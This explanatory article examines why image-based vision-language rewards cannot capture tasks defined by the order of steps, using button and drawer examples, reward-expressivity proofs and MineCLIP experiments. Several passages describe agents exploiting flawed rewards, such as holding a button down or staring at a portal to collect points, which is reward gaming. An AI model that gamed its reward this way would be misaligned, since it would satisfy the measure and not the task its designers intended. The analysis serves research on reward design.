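# Single-frame image rewards and video-language rewards for goals defined by order

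## Vision-language rewards and goals defined by order

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more of it. A programmer can write the reward rule for a board game in a line or two, but nobody has a good formula for "kneel" or "put the shopping away", and paying people to judge thousands of attempts is slow and expensive. A vision-language reward instead comes from a pretrained model, which takes in images or video of the agent together with a description of the task and computes how well the two match. The agent receives that score as its reward.

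Researchers have mostly used vision-language rewards for tasks with a recognisable end. Wybitul, Gunter and colleagues (2024) reviewed earlier work in *ViSTa Dataset* and found researchers using these models to check whether an agent had reached a particular outcome, such as a yellow block on top of a red one. In many everyday tasks, the order of the steps also matters. Someone who gives a patient a medicine before reading the dosage has done both steps in the wrong order. Whether a score computed from images can detect that error depends on the score's inputs and on exactly what the goal requires.

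### Agent, episode and reward

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, give a compact account of the usual learning loop. At step t the environment is in a state s_t, and the agent picks an action a_t according to its policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state. The environment moves to a new state, the agent receives a reward r_t, and the loop repeats. One complete attempt, from the starting state to the end, is an episode. Its rewards add up to the return:

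return = r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + …

The discount factor γ is greater than 0 and at most 1. When γ is below 1, later rewards count for less. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

In the standard version of this loop, the reward depends only on the latest state, the action taken and the state that followed. Researchers call such a reward Markovian. Earlier events in the episode affect it only if the current state carries a trace of them. This restriction is harmless for a goal like kneeling, but it causes problems for tasks whose steps must happen in a particular order.

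### Scoring a picture against a sentence

The simplest vision-language rewards use CLIP, a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. One network, the image encoder, turns a picture into a vector, which is just a list of some hundreds of numbers. The other, the text encoder, turns a sentence into a vector of the same length. The match between picture and sentence is then the cosine of the angle between the two vectors u and v:

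similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Their lengths do not affect it.

Untrained encoders would produce meaningless angles. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained theirs on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, using contrastive training. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs and computes the similarity of every image with every text, which gives N true pairs and N² − N false ones. The loss measures how well the model picks the right text for each image, and the right image for each text, from the N in the batch. Reducing the loss pulls the vectors of true pairs together and pushes those of false pairs apart. With their batch size of 32,768, every step compares 32,768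 true pairs with more than a billion false ones. The model only has to match whole texts to images, so it never has to reproduce the words.

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used the cosine directly as a reward. At each step they rendered an image of a simulated humanoid robot, encoded it with CLIP, and compared it with a short prompt such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". For each of eight tasks, a human rater watched 100 episodes and counted an episode as a success if the robot held the right pose for at least half of the time steps. The success rate was 100% on five tasks, including kneeling, the splits and the lotus position. It was 64% on "hands on hips" and 0% on "arms crossed" and "standing on one leg".

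These are strong results for a reward that took one sentence to write, but all eight tasks are poses that can be judged from a single photograph. Rocamonde and colleagues chose goal-based tasks because they are the easiest to specify with an image-text model, and named video encoders as the way to handle other kinds of tasks.

In one of their side experiments, the kneeling task succeeded in 36% of episodes with the simulator's original colours. More realistic textures on the robot and its surroundings raised that to 91%, and a better camera angle raised it to 100%, although the robot's body and the task had not changed. This kind of reward depends only on the picture, so two situations that look the same receive the same score even when they are different.

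### What a video-text model adds

A video-text model extends the same scheme from pictures to video. *Fine-Tuning Video-Text Contrastive Model for Primate Behavior Retrieval from Unlabeled Raw Videos* (2025) describes the common design, in which separate video and text encoders place matching pairs close together in a shared space and mismatched pairs far apart. Searching a video archive with a typed sentence and scoring an agent's behaviour against an instruction both work this way.

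Many systems that accept a video still encode it one frame at a time. *Intrinsic Temporal Adaptation of CLIP for Partially Relevant Video Retrieval* (2026) describes this as the standard practice in CLIP-based video search, where CLIP encodes each frame independently and a later operation combines the results. In that paper's baseline, a video's score is the score of its best-matching frame. Combining frame vectors into one is called pooling, and averaging is a common way to do it. Wybitul and colleagues, for example, applied CLIP to video by averaging the vectors of 32 equally spaced frames. This procedure is order-blind, because reordering the frames does not change their average or the resulting score.

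To do better, a model must relate frames to one another before computing the final score. *TempRet* (2026), a video-search system, does this with a small transformer, a type of neural network that relates the items of a sequence to each other. Its CLIP encoder first produces one vector per frame, describing only what is visible in that frame. The transformer then turns these vectors into a representation of the whole clip.

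A single-frame reward is computed from one image at a time, and the term also covers sums and averages of such scores over an episode. A video-language reward comes from a model that takes several frames together as one input. This allows the order of the frames to affect the score, but the effect may be absent or too small to matter. The number of frames also limits what the model can detect. ViCLIP, a video-text model that Wybitul and colleagues tested beside CLIP, takes 8 equally spaced frames from a video of any length. In a 40-second recording, the frames are about five seconds apart, so the model can miss a brief event that happens between them.

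A model that receives video may still score only the outcome. Wybitul and colleagues point out that even when earlier systems gave a model the whole episode, the model usually judged whether the agent had reached a certain outcome. They contrast this with supervising the process, which means judging how the episode unfolds. Vision-language models do not yet perform well at either. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that they are far worse at rewarding robot tasks than at working with images or text.

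### Goals as sets of episodes

Identifying what a reward misses requires a definition of the goal that does not already assume a reward. One convenient definition treats a goal as the set of episodes that count as success. Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2011) use nearly the same idea in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*. They define a behaviour as a set of finite sequences of states, and they let the reward depend on the whole sequence so far. They also single out the feasible sequences, in which some available action can lead from each state to the next. Feasibility matters because many wrong orders are physically impossible, so a reward does not have to discourage them. For example, a robot cannot put a cup into a cupboard through a shut door.

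Success at a final-state goal depends on how the world looks at the end, not on how the robot got there. Examples include kneeling and having the yellow block on the red block.

An ordered goal requires events to happen in a particular order. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), an agent on a grid earns a reward of 1 for going to a coffee machine and then to an office, and otherwise earns 0. An agent in the office may have fetched the coffee first or walked straight there. Its position is the same in both cases, so position alone cannot determine the reward. Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2017), in *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)*, give two more ordered goals: always closing a door after opening it, and providing coffee only after someone has asked for it.

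A process goal concerns how something is done, or what holds along the way, regardless of the end state. Thiébaux and colleagues imagine a care robot that must make sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours. The robot can succeed on one day and fail on another even if the patient takes the same number of pills, because the goal depends on the time between them. Other process goals forbid something throughout, and a single frame can show a violation of some of these, such as a picture of the robot inside a room it must never enter.

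Real tasks mix these kinds of goals. Toro Icarte and colleagues use a version of the coffee task in which the agent must also avoid stepping on and breaking decorations. The original coffee task has an ordered goal, avoiding the decorations is a process goal, and an episode must satisfy both.

A Markovian reward can depend on the order of events if the state records the relevant history. Thiébaux and colleagues show how to add such a record to the state. For example, to reward an agent only the first time it achieves a result, the state needs just one extra bit that records whether the result has already occurred. This approach is difficult to use with a vision-language reward because its input is images, and the bit does not appear in them.

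A goal depends on order in the sense that matters here if two feasible episodes contain the same frames in different orders and end on the same frame, but only one succeeds. Requiring the same last frame excludes final-state goals such as kneeling. A robot that stands and then kneels produces the same frames as one that kneels and then stands, but only the first ends up kneeling. Finding such a pair of episodes proves that order matters, while failing to find one may just mean that the wrong order always leaves some visible trace. The test also includes some goals that are not ordered in the strict sense, such as the pill schedule.

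### The buttons and the drawer

For example, a robot may have to press a red button and then a blue one. Both buttons spring back when released, so once the robot returns to its resting position, the scene looks the same as it did at the start. The final frame is also the same if the robot presses blue first. The frames in between can match too, because the arm can move from rest to red, then to blue and back to rest, or follow the same path in reverse. The incorrect episode then contains the same frames as the correct one, in reverse order.

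In the second example, the robot must open a drawer, put an object in and close the drawer. If the camera shows the drawer but not where the object starts, closing the drawer empty leaves the same final image as a correct episode. The example comes from *RoboLongR* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026), whose simulated training tasks also include pushing buttons in a specified order.

The table reduces each episode to five snapshots with the robot's arm out of view.

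| Episode | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, then blue | both up | red down | both up | blue down | both up | yes |
| Blue, then red | both up | blue down | both up | red down | both up | no |
| Object stored | closed | open, empty | open, empty | open, object inside | closed | yes |
| Drawer closed empty | closed | open, empty | open, empty | open, empty | closed | no |
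| Object put in, then removed | closed | open, empty | open, object inside | open, empty | closed | no |

The two button episodes clearly pass the test for an ordered goal. For the drawer, the failure that passes is the one in the bottom row, where the robot puts the object in and takes it out again before closing the drawer. Its five snapshots are those of the correct episode with the third and fourth swapped. An episode in which the robot closes the drawer without ever putting the object in does not pass. It has the right last frame but lacks the frame with the object inside, so a reward that used every frame could in principle be used to distinguish it from the correct episode.

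The drawer also differs from the buttons in what remains at the end. Someone could open the drawer afterwards and check for the object, even though the final image doesn't show whether it is there. Once the buttons have sprung back, the only record of the order of the presses is in the video or in somebody's memory.

In reinforcement learning, the reward conveys the task to the agent, so all this affects what the agent learns. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the task a designer has in mind from the reward used to express it. When the task ranks one episode above another, the reward counts as expressing the task only if the returns rank the two the same way. A goal defined as a set of episodes is the simplest such ranking, with every success above every failure. If red-then-blue and blue-then-red earn equal returns, the reward fails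 that condition, and no amount of training on it can favour the intended order. The agent may still learn to press red first, but only because of something irrelevant, such as red being closer to where the arm starts. In the drawer task, the reward can even favour failure. The drawer starts closed, so the first frame looks the same as the last frame of a success. If the model scores a closed drawer above an open one, with or without the object inside, the agent collects the most reward by never touching the drawer.

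## Why single-frame scores cannot represent order

A reward that combines the scores of separate images can lose the images' order, however good each score is. For some goals, therefore, a better model or camera angle cannot help. Either might fix an error like scoring a closed drawer higher than an open one, which looks like a fault in one model.

### From frame scores to a reward

Take a fixed task description and write f(x) for the score that a model such as CLIP gives to a frame x. An episode produces frames x_0, x_1, …, x_T, and researchers have mainly used three ways of turning their scores into a reward:

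- A last-frame score pays f(x_T) when the episode ends and nothing before that. The developers of RoboCLIP, a reward that compares whole videos, also tried CLIP in this form.
- A summed score pays f(x_t) at every step, so the return is f(x_0) + γ f(x_1) + γ² f(x_2) + …
- A thresholded score pays 1 for a frame that passes some cutoff and 0 for any other frame.

Rocamonde and colleagues used the summed score. Their humanoid episodes lasted 100 steps, with γ = 0.95. They also tested the score on two standard control problems, CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and MountainCar, where it drives an underpowered car up a hill. Agents reached 100% success on both, but on MountainCar only after the researchers rendered the hill and the car with realistic textures. On the humanoid kneeling task, the largest of four CLIP models produced a 100% success rate and the other three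 produced 0%.

These are all final-state goals, and the checks on the reward covered only goals of this kind. To judge a reward without training an agent, Rocamonde and colleagues labelled single images by whether they showed the goal, and measured how well the CLIP score separated the two groups. Shuffling the frames changes neither these labels nor the human rater's count of time steps in the right pose, so neither check could have exposed a mistake about order.

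Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, used a thresholded score. They compared each frame with the requested goal l and with a fixed set of other goals l′, and turned the similarities s into a probability:

p(x, l) = exp(s(x, l)/τ) / Σ exp(s(x, l′)/τ)

The sum is over all goals in the set, and the temperature τ controls how sharply the probability favours the best match. As soon as p exceeds a cutoff β, the agent receives a reward of 1 and the episode ends. If no frame passes the cutoff, the episode times out with no reward.

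Baumli and colleagues trained agents in a simulated house and on an emulated Android phone. In the house, the agent had to find an object, lift one, or pick one up and place it near another. On the phone, it had to open a named app, drawn either from ten common apps or from a larger set with fifty more. The agents saw only the model's reward during training, but their true success rose along with it. A gap remained between the two measures, though the researchers never saw true success fall while the model's reward kept climbing. Scaling the model from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters made the rewards more accurate and the agents better.

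A picture of the two objects side by side is enough to judge "pick and place", even though the phrase describes a sequence. In the phone experiments, prompts that described the finished state, such as "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android", worked better than prompts with the verb "open". Baumli and colleagues suspect that this reflects the captions in CLIP's training data. It also fits the limits of a still image, since a screenshot can show an open app but not the act of opening it.

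### Swapping the frames

Addition gives the same result in any order, so two episodes with the same frames have the same undiscounted sum of frame scores and the same average. A last-frame score depends only on x_T, so two episodes with the same last frame get the same reward whatever happened earlier. The pairs of episodes that prove a goal depends on order have the same frames and the same last frame, so the two episodes in each pair get the same reward under both methods.

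Suppose the instruction for the two spring-loaded buttons is to press red and then blue, and the model scores a frame with both buttons up at 0.20, one with red down at 0.27 and one with blue down at 0.26. These scores are invented for illustration.

| Episode | Frame scores | Sum | Last frame | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, then blue | 0.20, 0.27, 0.20, 0.26, 0.20 | 1.13 | 0.20 | yes |
| Blue, then red | 0.20, 0.26, 0.20, 0.27, 0.20 | 1.13 | 0.20 | no |
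| Red twice | 0.20, 0.27, 0.20, 0.27, 0.20 | 1.14 | 0.20 | no |
| Red held down | 0.20, 0.27, 0.27, 0.27, 0.27 | 1.28 | 0.27 | no |
| No press | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | no |

The correct episode scores the same as its reverse and lower than two episodes in which the agent never touches the blue button. An agent that maximises the sum will press the red button and hold it down. The same incentive helps with kneeling, where the whole task is to stay in the highest-scoring pose.

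Discounting breaks the tie, because the two presses now carry different weights. Red comes at step 1 in the correct episode and at step 3 in the reversed one, so the returns differ by

(γ − γ³)(0.27 − 0.26)

For any γ between 0 and 1, the discounted return favours red first, but only because the red frame scores higher than the blue one. If the two scores were swapped, the same formula would favour blue first, even though the instruction is the same. At γ = 0.95, the right order scores only about 0.0009 more than the reverse order, while holding red down scores about 0.13 more than the right order.

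No choice of scores for the frames with both buttons up, red down and blue down makes red-then-blue the best episode. Call the last two scores R and B. Red-then-blue beats blue-then-red only if (γ − γ³)(R − B) is positive, which requires R > B. But then pressing red a second time instead of pressing blue gains γ³(R − B), so "red twice" beats the right order. With no discount, the two orders tie.

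The thresholded score fails differently, because no cutoff delays the reward until a second press. Its probability p depends on a single frame, so it has one value for each of the three scenes. Suppose p is highest with red down and lowest with both buttons up. If the cutoff is between the values for red and blue, the episode ends when the agent presses red, so the blue press never happens. If the cutoff is low enough that blue also passes, pressing either button ends the episode. If it is below all three values, the agent is rewarded for doing nothing, and if it is above all three, the agent is never rewarded. The same holds with the colours exchanged if p is highest with blue down.

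Rocamonde and colleagues expected larger models to overcome most of CLIP's limitations as a reward, and their kneeling result supports this for poses. That expectation fails for the buttons, because a larger model would change the values of r, R and B, but the argument holds for any values.

Rewards that don't use images can also lose order. *Temporal Video-Language Alignment Network for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) criticises LEARN, an earlier language-based reward, for this. LEARN summarises an episode by how often the agent took each action and predicts how well that summary fits an instruction. For "Jump over the skull while going to the left", it gives higher scores to episodes with many jumps and moves to the left, whether or not the agent jumped over the skull. A sum of frame scores similarly depends on how often scenes appear, not when they appear.

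### When one frame is enough

The argument applies only when a task has two feasible episodes with the same frames and the same ending. Many multi-step tasks have no such pair, and a single-frame reward can work for them.

The final scene sometimes shows the order of earlier steps. Builders normally place the bottom block of a tower before the blocks above it, so a photograph of the tower also shows the order of building. But a final scene can leave out part of the history. For example, a painted wall looks much the same whether or not someone primed it first.

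In other tasks, physics allows only one order, so the reward does not have to express it. The car in MountainCar is too weak to drive straight up the hill, so it has to back up the opposite slope first to gather speed. Rocamonde and colleagues used a CLIP prompt that mentions only a car at the peak, and the agent still learned to back up first because it could not reach the peak any other way.

An image can also show evidence of an earlier event. Suppose pressing the red button switches on a lamp that stays lit. A model could then score a frame with blue down and the lamp on much higher than one with blue down and the lamp off, so the agent would have to press red before it could reach the high-scoring scene. This works only if the model detects the lamp and connects it with the instruction, which is far from certain. For example, the humanoid never learned to cross its arms, and Rocamonde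 and colleagues suspect that CLIP could not distinguish crossed arms from ordinary standing.

A designer could instead paste earlier frames into the corner of the current one. The model would then receive several frames as one input, so the reward would be a video-language reward, even if the encoder was built for photographs.

### Rewards that depend on history

Planning researchers studied this problem long before anyone used CLIP as a reward. *Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) proposed non-Markovian rewards, which depend on everything that has happened so far. It expresses the conditions for reward as formulas in a temporal logic with operators for "in the previous state", "at some point in the past", "always in the past" and "since". The agent receives a reward at each step where the formula is true of the episode so far.

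One of their patterns covers responses to a command. It pays the agent when a goal G holds, provided that a command C came earlier:

G now, and C at some point in the past

If G is "blue is down" and C is "red is down", the formula rewards red-then-blue but not blue-then-red. It gives the reward at every step while the agent holds blue down, and Bacchus and colleagues use "since" to limit the reward to the first success after the command. The formula also rewards blue, red, blue, so a task that forbids an early blue press needs another condition.

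They also show that even "achieve G" has several meanings. The simplest formula gives reward in every state where G holds, so the agent collects more the longer it stays there. A summed frame score behaves the same way, which is why holding red down wins. Rewarding only the first arrival requires the condition "G now, and never before", which already refers to the past.

Standard algorithms for finding the best policy assume a Markovian reward, so Bacchus and colleagues gave a procedure for restoring one. It adds a label to each state with just enough history to decide whether the formulas are true. The procedure determines what the labels must contain by starting from a formula that should hold now and deriving what must have been true one step earlier. For the buttons, the scene with both up splits into two states, one in which the agent has already pressed red and one in which it hasn't.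 The reward can then depend on the labelled state alone. Reward machines track history in a similar way, using a small set of stages.

The agent needs this label too, just as the reward does. When both buttons are up, the agent should press red at the start and blue later. A policy that receives only the current image has to treat both moments alike, so it cannot reliably carry out the task even with a perfect reward. Bacchus and colleagues therefore let the action depend on the whole history.

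Abel and colleagues later studied how much a Markovian reward can express if nobody adds such labels. They proved that some tasks have no suitable reward at all. In their smallest example, an agent passes through two states and chooses action 1 or action 2 in each. The task is to use each action exactly once, so "1 then 2" and "2 then 1" are good, while "1 then 1" and "2 then 2" are bad. Write R(s, a) for the reward for taking action a in state s. The returns of the two good episodes add up to

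R(s_0, 1) + R(s_0, 2) + γ [R(s_1, 1) + R(s_1, 2)]

and the returns of the two bad episodes add up to exactly the same amount. Both good episodes therefore cannot beat both bad ones, whatever the rewards are.

A plain sum of frame scores also fails when the agent must press each button once, in either order. With the invented scores, the two presses contribute 0.53 in a correct episode, 0.54 if the agent presses red twice and 0.52 if it presses blue twice. Whatever the scores, the correct total lies between the other two or equals both, so the sum can't rank pressing one of each above both alternatives.

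Another of their examples is a process goal in which an agent on a grid may go in any direction, as long as it always keeps to the same one. If the state records only the agent's position, no Markovian reward ranks the four acceptable policies above all others, because the position does not show which way the agent moved before.

Abel and colleagues also checked how common such tasks are. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions, and computed the share of sets that a reward could express. The share was below 100% in nearly every setting, and it fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. These shares don't carry over to real tasks such as household chores, because they come from random policies in toy environments, but they suggest that the failures aren't limited to a few contrived examples.

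For any finite environment, their method can also decide whether a suitable reward exists. It writes each requirement that one episode must beat another as an inequality in the unknown rewards, then solves the inequalities together. The button example is small enough to solve by hand. Beating the reversed order requires R > B and beating "red twice" requires B > R, so no suitable reward exists.

These results depend on what counts as the state. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that Abel and colleagues define both the preferences and the reward over the same state space, the one that describes how the environment changes. If the state includes a record of past presses, a reward can easily express the button task. This is a fair point about rewards in general, but it helps single-frame rewards little, because they can use only what one image shows. The rewards in Abel and colleagues'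 proofs may use the full state and the action taken.

Using several rewards at once does not solve the problem either. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, some multidimensional reward can pick out that set. A single reward cannot always do this, but each of those policies still chooses its action from the current state alone. Red-then-blue is a preference between whole episodes, which the paper leaves to future work.

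### Training a frame encoder on video

CLIP learned from photographs and captions, so a frame encoder trained on video might do better. In *Provable Ordering and Continuity in Vision-Language Pretraining for Generalizable Embodied Agents*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built such an encoder, AcTOL, by training CLIP further on videos of people working in kitchens. Some earlier methods had matched a clip's description to its last frame or later frames. Zhang and colleagues objected that the action may finish early and the clip may end with something unrelated.

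AcTOL uses the spacing of the frames instead. Let s(x) be the similarity between a frame and the description. For two frames x_i and x_j, the training compares

gap(i, j) = |s(x_i) − s(x_j)|

The loss falls when frames close together in time have a smaller gap than frames further apart. A second loss makes the frame vectors change smoothly. It takes two frames and pulls the vectors of the frames between them towards the straight line connecting the two frames' vectors, but lets them stray furthest from it midway.

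To use AcTOL as a reward, Zhang and colleagues take the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the current frame and the instruction. They tested it on three clips that each contain two actions in a row. In a kitchen clip with the instruction "open cupboard", the score rose until the cupboard was open and fell as the next action began. The scores from two earlier encoders, R3M and DecisionNCE, kept rising after the cupboard was open. The other two clips showed people and robots performing an action and then its opposite. Only AcTOL's score rose during the instructed action and fell as it was reversed.

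A score that stops rising when the action is complete is useful, since an agent should not get a higher score by carrying on with something else. But the evidence is only three recorded clips, which cannot show what an agent would do if it were trying to maximise the score. The paper's control experiments trained robots by imitation, using AcTOL's vectors as input, so they did not test the reward. They did show large gains, including a 49% improvement over the best earlier method in a simulated kitchen with only five demonstrations, which is good evidence that the vectors describe the scene well.

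AcTOL scores each frame separately, so its rising and falling curve does not show that it represents the order of events. A picture of a half-open cupboard gets the same score whether the door is opening or closing. Playing the clip backwards would reverse the sequence of scores but leave their sum unchanged.

The "ordering" in the paper's title refers to distance in time, not direction. Both losses depend on how far apart in time two frames are, not which came first, so playing every training video backwards would leave them unchanged. A perfect fit would make the score move steadily one way through a clip, but the losses don't determine whether it goes up or down. The direction presumably comes from the CLIP weights AcTOL starts with, which already link "open cupboard" to pictures of open cupboards.

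For the buttons, AcTOL would again assign one number to each of three states (both up, red down and blue down), and no choice of numbers can represent the order of the presses. Real frames vary more than this, and training on video might help an encoder guess which way something is moving from motion blur or the angle of an arm. But these clues only show current motion, and they are gone once the arm is back at rest.

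Comparing two frames can recover direction. Zhang and colleagues describe DecisionNCE as learning by matching a clip's description to the difference between the vectors of its first and last frames. Reversing the clip flips the sign of that difference, so opening a cupboard and closing it give opposite results. But in the button task, the first and last frames are the same, so the difference is zero in either order. The comparison has to include frames from the middle of the episode.

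## Scoring short clips with MineCLIP

MineCLIP scores 16 frames together against a sentence, so its reward can depend on what happens in the middle of a clip. *MINEDOJO* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced it for Minecraft, a game in which players explore a world of blocks, gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. MineCLIP is part of the MineDojo package, which also includes a game simulator with thousands of tasks and more than 730,000 narrated YouTube videos. It has two versions. One averages the frames and ignores their order, while the other could use that order, so comparing them partially tests whether order helps.

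### From gameplay videos to a reward

People who record Minecraft videos tend to talk about what they are doing, so a transcript can serve as a rough caption. Fan and colleagues searched the transcripts for the names of creatures, blocks and items, and took 640,000 matching passages. For each passage, they cut a clip around a random moment. They describe the clips as 16 seconds long, though their appendix gives a range of 8 to 16 seconds. They took 16 equally spaced frames from each clip, roughly half a second to a second apart.

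MineCLIP scores a clip in four stages:

1. CLIP's image encoder turns each frame into a vector of 512 numbers. Fan and colleagues retrained only its last two layers.
2. An aggregator combines the 16 vectors into one, and a small extra network adjusts the result.
3. CLIP's text encoder, again with only the last two layers retrained, encodes the sentence.
4. The similarity of the two vectors gives the score.

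Fan and colleagues trained MineCLIP contrastively, as CLIP was trained, using clips and their transcripts as the matching pairs. The two versions differ only in the aggregator. MineCLIP[avg] averages the frame vectors, while MineCLIP[attn] passes them through a two-layer transformer.

While an agent trains, MineCLIP scores its latest 16 frames at every step. It compares them with the goal, such as "shear a sheep", and with descriptions of other tasks, such as "milk a cow" and "hunt a sheep". The similarities give a probability P_t that the goal is the best match among these descriptions. The reward is

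r_t = max(P_t − 1/N, 0)

where N is the number of descriptions, including the goal. Random guessing would give a probability of 1/N, so the agent earns nothing unless the match beats chance. With 32 descriptions, 1/N is about 0.03, and a probability of 0.40 earns a reward of about 0.37. Fan and colleagues call this formula Direct.

Subtracting 1/N made a large difference. With MineCLIP[attn] and the Direct formula, agents milked a cow in 64.5% of episodes and hunted one in 83.5%. With P_t alone as the reward, those rates fell to 8.6% and 0%.

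Direct worked less well for things that stay in one place, such as a portal. Agents could stand and stare at the portal, collecting reward at every step, just as an agent paid by a summed frame score would hold down the red button. For such tasks, Fan and colleagues used the change in probability instead, a formula they call Delta:

r_t = P_t − P_{t−1}

The agent now earns nothing by staring. But when these rewards are added up over an episode without discounting, the intermediate terms cancel. The return is then the last probability minus the first, and nothing in between affects it. The paper's discount factor of 0.99 changes this slightly by giving more weight to early gains, which favours reaching the portal quickly.

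### What sixteen frames can cover

Minecraft normally updates its world 20 times a second. If the agent acts once per update, the latest 16 frames cover 0.8 seconds of play. The training clips spread the same number of frames over 8 to 16 seconds, so the frames are 10 to 20 times closer together when MineCLIP is used as a reward. A training clip might show a player walking up to a cow and milking it, but a 0.8-second window would rarely show both actions. Anything the transformer learned about events several seconds apart is probably of little use when scoring such short windows.

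*Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of methods for breaking long tasks into shorter ones, correctly calls the MineCLIP reward non-Markovian, because it depends on a sequence of observations. But each sequence covers only 16 steps, which is less than a second at 20 steps per second. That is 8% of a short Minecraft task of 200 steps (10 seconds) and about 0.13% of a task of 12,000 steps (10 minutes).

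Suppose the two spring-loaded buttons both stay up for at least 16 frames before, between and after the presses, and all these resting frames look alike. No window contains frames from both presses. If the agent swaps the presses, the episode produces the same windows in a different order and ends on the same one. The undiscounted sum of the window scores is therefore the same for red-then-blue and blue-then-red, and so is the score of the last window. This holds for any model that scores the windows separately, however well it detects order within each one. It is the same argument that ruled out single-frame rewards, with windows in place of frames.

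MineCLIP[attn] could in principle distinguish the two orders if both presses fall within the same window. MineCLIP[avg] averages the frames, so it could not distinguish them even with a longer window.

A designer could lengthen the window by keeping only one frame in 20. The 16 frames would then span about 16 seconds, as in many of the training clips, and both presses would often fit. But the model could miss a press that lasted less than a second, and most of a 10-minute task would still fall outside the window.

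The agents in these experiments also had little of the memory needed for a task like the button task. Each policy received only the current image, readings such as position and direction, and the agent's previous action.

### Averaging against attention

Fan and colleagues tested both versions on 12 tasks. They trained each agent three times with different random seeds and ran 200 test episodes per seed. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the spread across seeds after the ±.

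| Task | MineCLIP[avg] | MineCLIP[attn] |
|---|---|---|
| Milk Cow | 6.5 ± 3.5 | 64.5 ± 37.1 |
| Hunt Cow | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 83.5 ± 7.1 |
| Shear Sheep | 0.6 ± 0.2 | 12.1 ± 9.1 |
| Hunt Sheep | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 8.1 ± 4.1 |
| Combat Spider | 60.1 ± 42.5 | 80.5 ± 13.0 |
| Combat Zombie | 72.3 ± 6.4 | 47.3 ± 10.6 |
| Combat Pigman | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 1.6 ± 2.3 |
| Combat Enderman | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Find Nether Portal | 89.8 ± 5.7 | 37.4 ± 40.8 |
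| Find Ocean | 54.3 ± 40.7 | 33.4 ± 45.6 |
| Dig Hole | 88.1 ± 13.3 | 91.6 ± 5.9 |
| Lay Carpet | 98.8 ± 1.0 | 97.6 ± 1.9 |

The transformer did better on seven tasks and averaging did better on four. Many of the differences are hard to interpret because results varied so much between seeds, as with the transformer on Milk Cow and Find Nether Portal. Two gaps are large compared with this variation. The transformer was far ahead on Hunt Cow, and averaging was ahead on Combat Zombie.

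Frame order plausibly helped with hunting. A cow runs away when hit, so the agent has to chase it. The cow looks larger as the agent gets closer and smaller as it escapes. The average of the frames can be the same in both cases, but a transformer that is sensitive to order could tell them apart even within 0.8 seconds.

But the transformer also has trainable parameters, which averaging lacks, and it can give more weight to some frames than to others, such as the few in which the cow is clearly visible. This weighting could help without any use of order. A cleaner experiment would keep the transformer and shuffle the 16 frames before scoring them, as researchers have done with general video models.

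MineDojo calls the first eight tasks in the table programmatic tasks because the simulator can check whether the agent succeeded. On these tasks, agents received a reward for actual success in addition to MineCLIP's score. Agents trained on the success reward alone never milked a cow and hunted one in only 0.3% of episodes, so MineCLIP clearly helped them learn. But it may only have had to bring the agent near the right animal often enough for the success reward to teach the rest.

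None of the 12 tasks behind Fan and colleagues' results is defined by the order of several steps. The agent must reach a cow before milking it, but the game enforces that order. For programmatic tasks, MineDojo defines success as a function of the current state of the world, so two episodes that end in the same state are judged the same way. Wybitul and colleagues later assembled Minecraft videos of sequential tasks.

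The last four tasks in the table are creative tasks, for which the simulator has no success check. MineCLIP supplied the whole reward, and MineCLIP[attn] was also used to determine which test episodes had succeeded. An agent that learned to exploit a mistake in MineCLIP[attn] could therefore have been rewarded for it in training and counted as successful in testing. This cannot easily explain the portal result, because the agents trained with averaging scored higher even when MineCLIP[attn] was used to evaluate them.

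To test how well MineCLIP separates success from failure, Fan and colleagues had people collect 100 successful and 100 failed episodes for each creative task. They averaged MineCLIP's score over each episode, split the averages into two clusters and counted the higher-scoring cluster as successes. They measured agreement with the human labels by F1 score, which is 100 when the labels match exactly. F1 ranged from 97.4 to 100 for MineCLIP[attn] and from 98.4 to 100 for MineCLIP[avg]. Ordinary CLIP's F1 was 98.4 for finding an ocean but only 48.7 for finding a portal.

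These scores are excellent, but an order-blind model judged the four tasks almost perfectly, which shows that the tasks depend little on order. Fan and colleagues also tested five harder tasks with YouTube clips, and agreement was lower. MineCLIP[attn] scored higher than MineCLIP[avg] on "build a house" (63.7 against 37.4) but lower on "build a swimming pool" (85.0 against 94.7). These results give little evidence about order, because the negative examples did not show the same building steps in a different sequence.

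### The same reward in other experiments

Later experiments give another reason not to read much into the gap between averaging and attention. In *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft*, Jiang, Yue and colleagues (2023) retested the released MineCLIP model with agents that had a recurrent network, which carries information from earlier steps. They left out self-imitation, a technique from the original experiments in which the agent also learns to copy its own best episodes. In *VLM-AR3L*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested MineCLIP[attn] as a baseline, also without self-imitation. They gave their agents no true success reward and used MineCLIP's raw score without subtracting the chance level.

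| Task | Original experiment | Agent with memory | Raw MineCLIP score only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk Cow | 64.5% | 84.1% | 31% |
| Shear Sheep | 12.1% | 73.2% | 20% |
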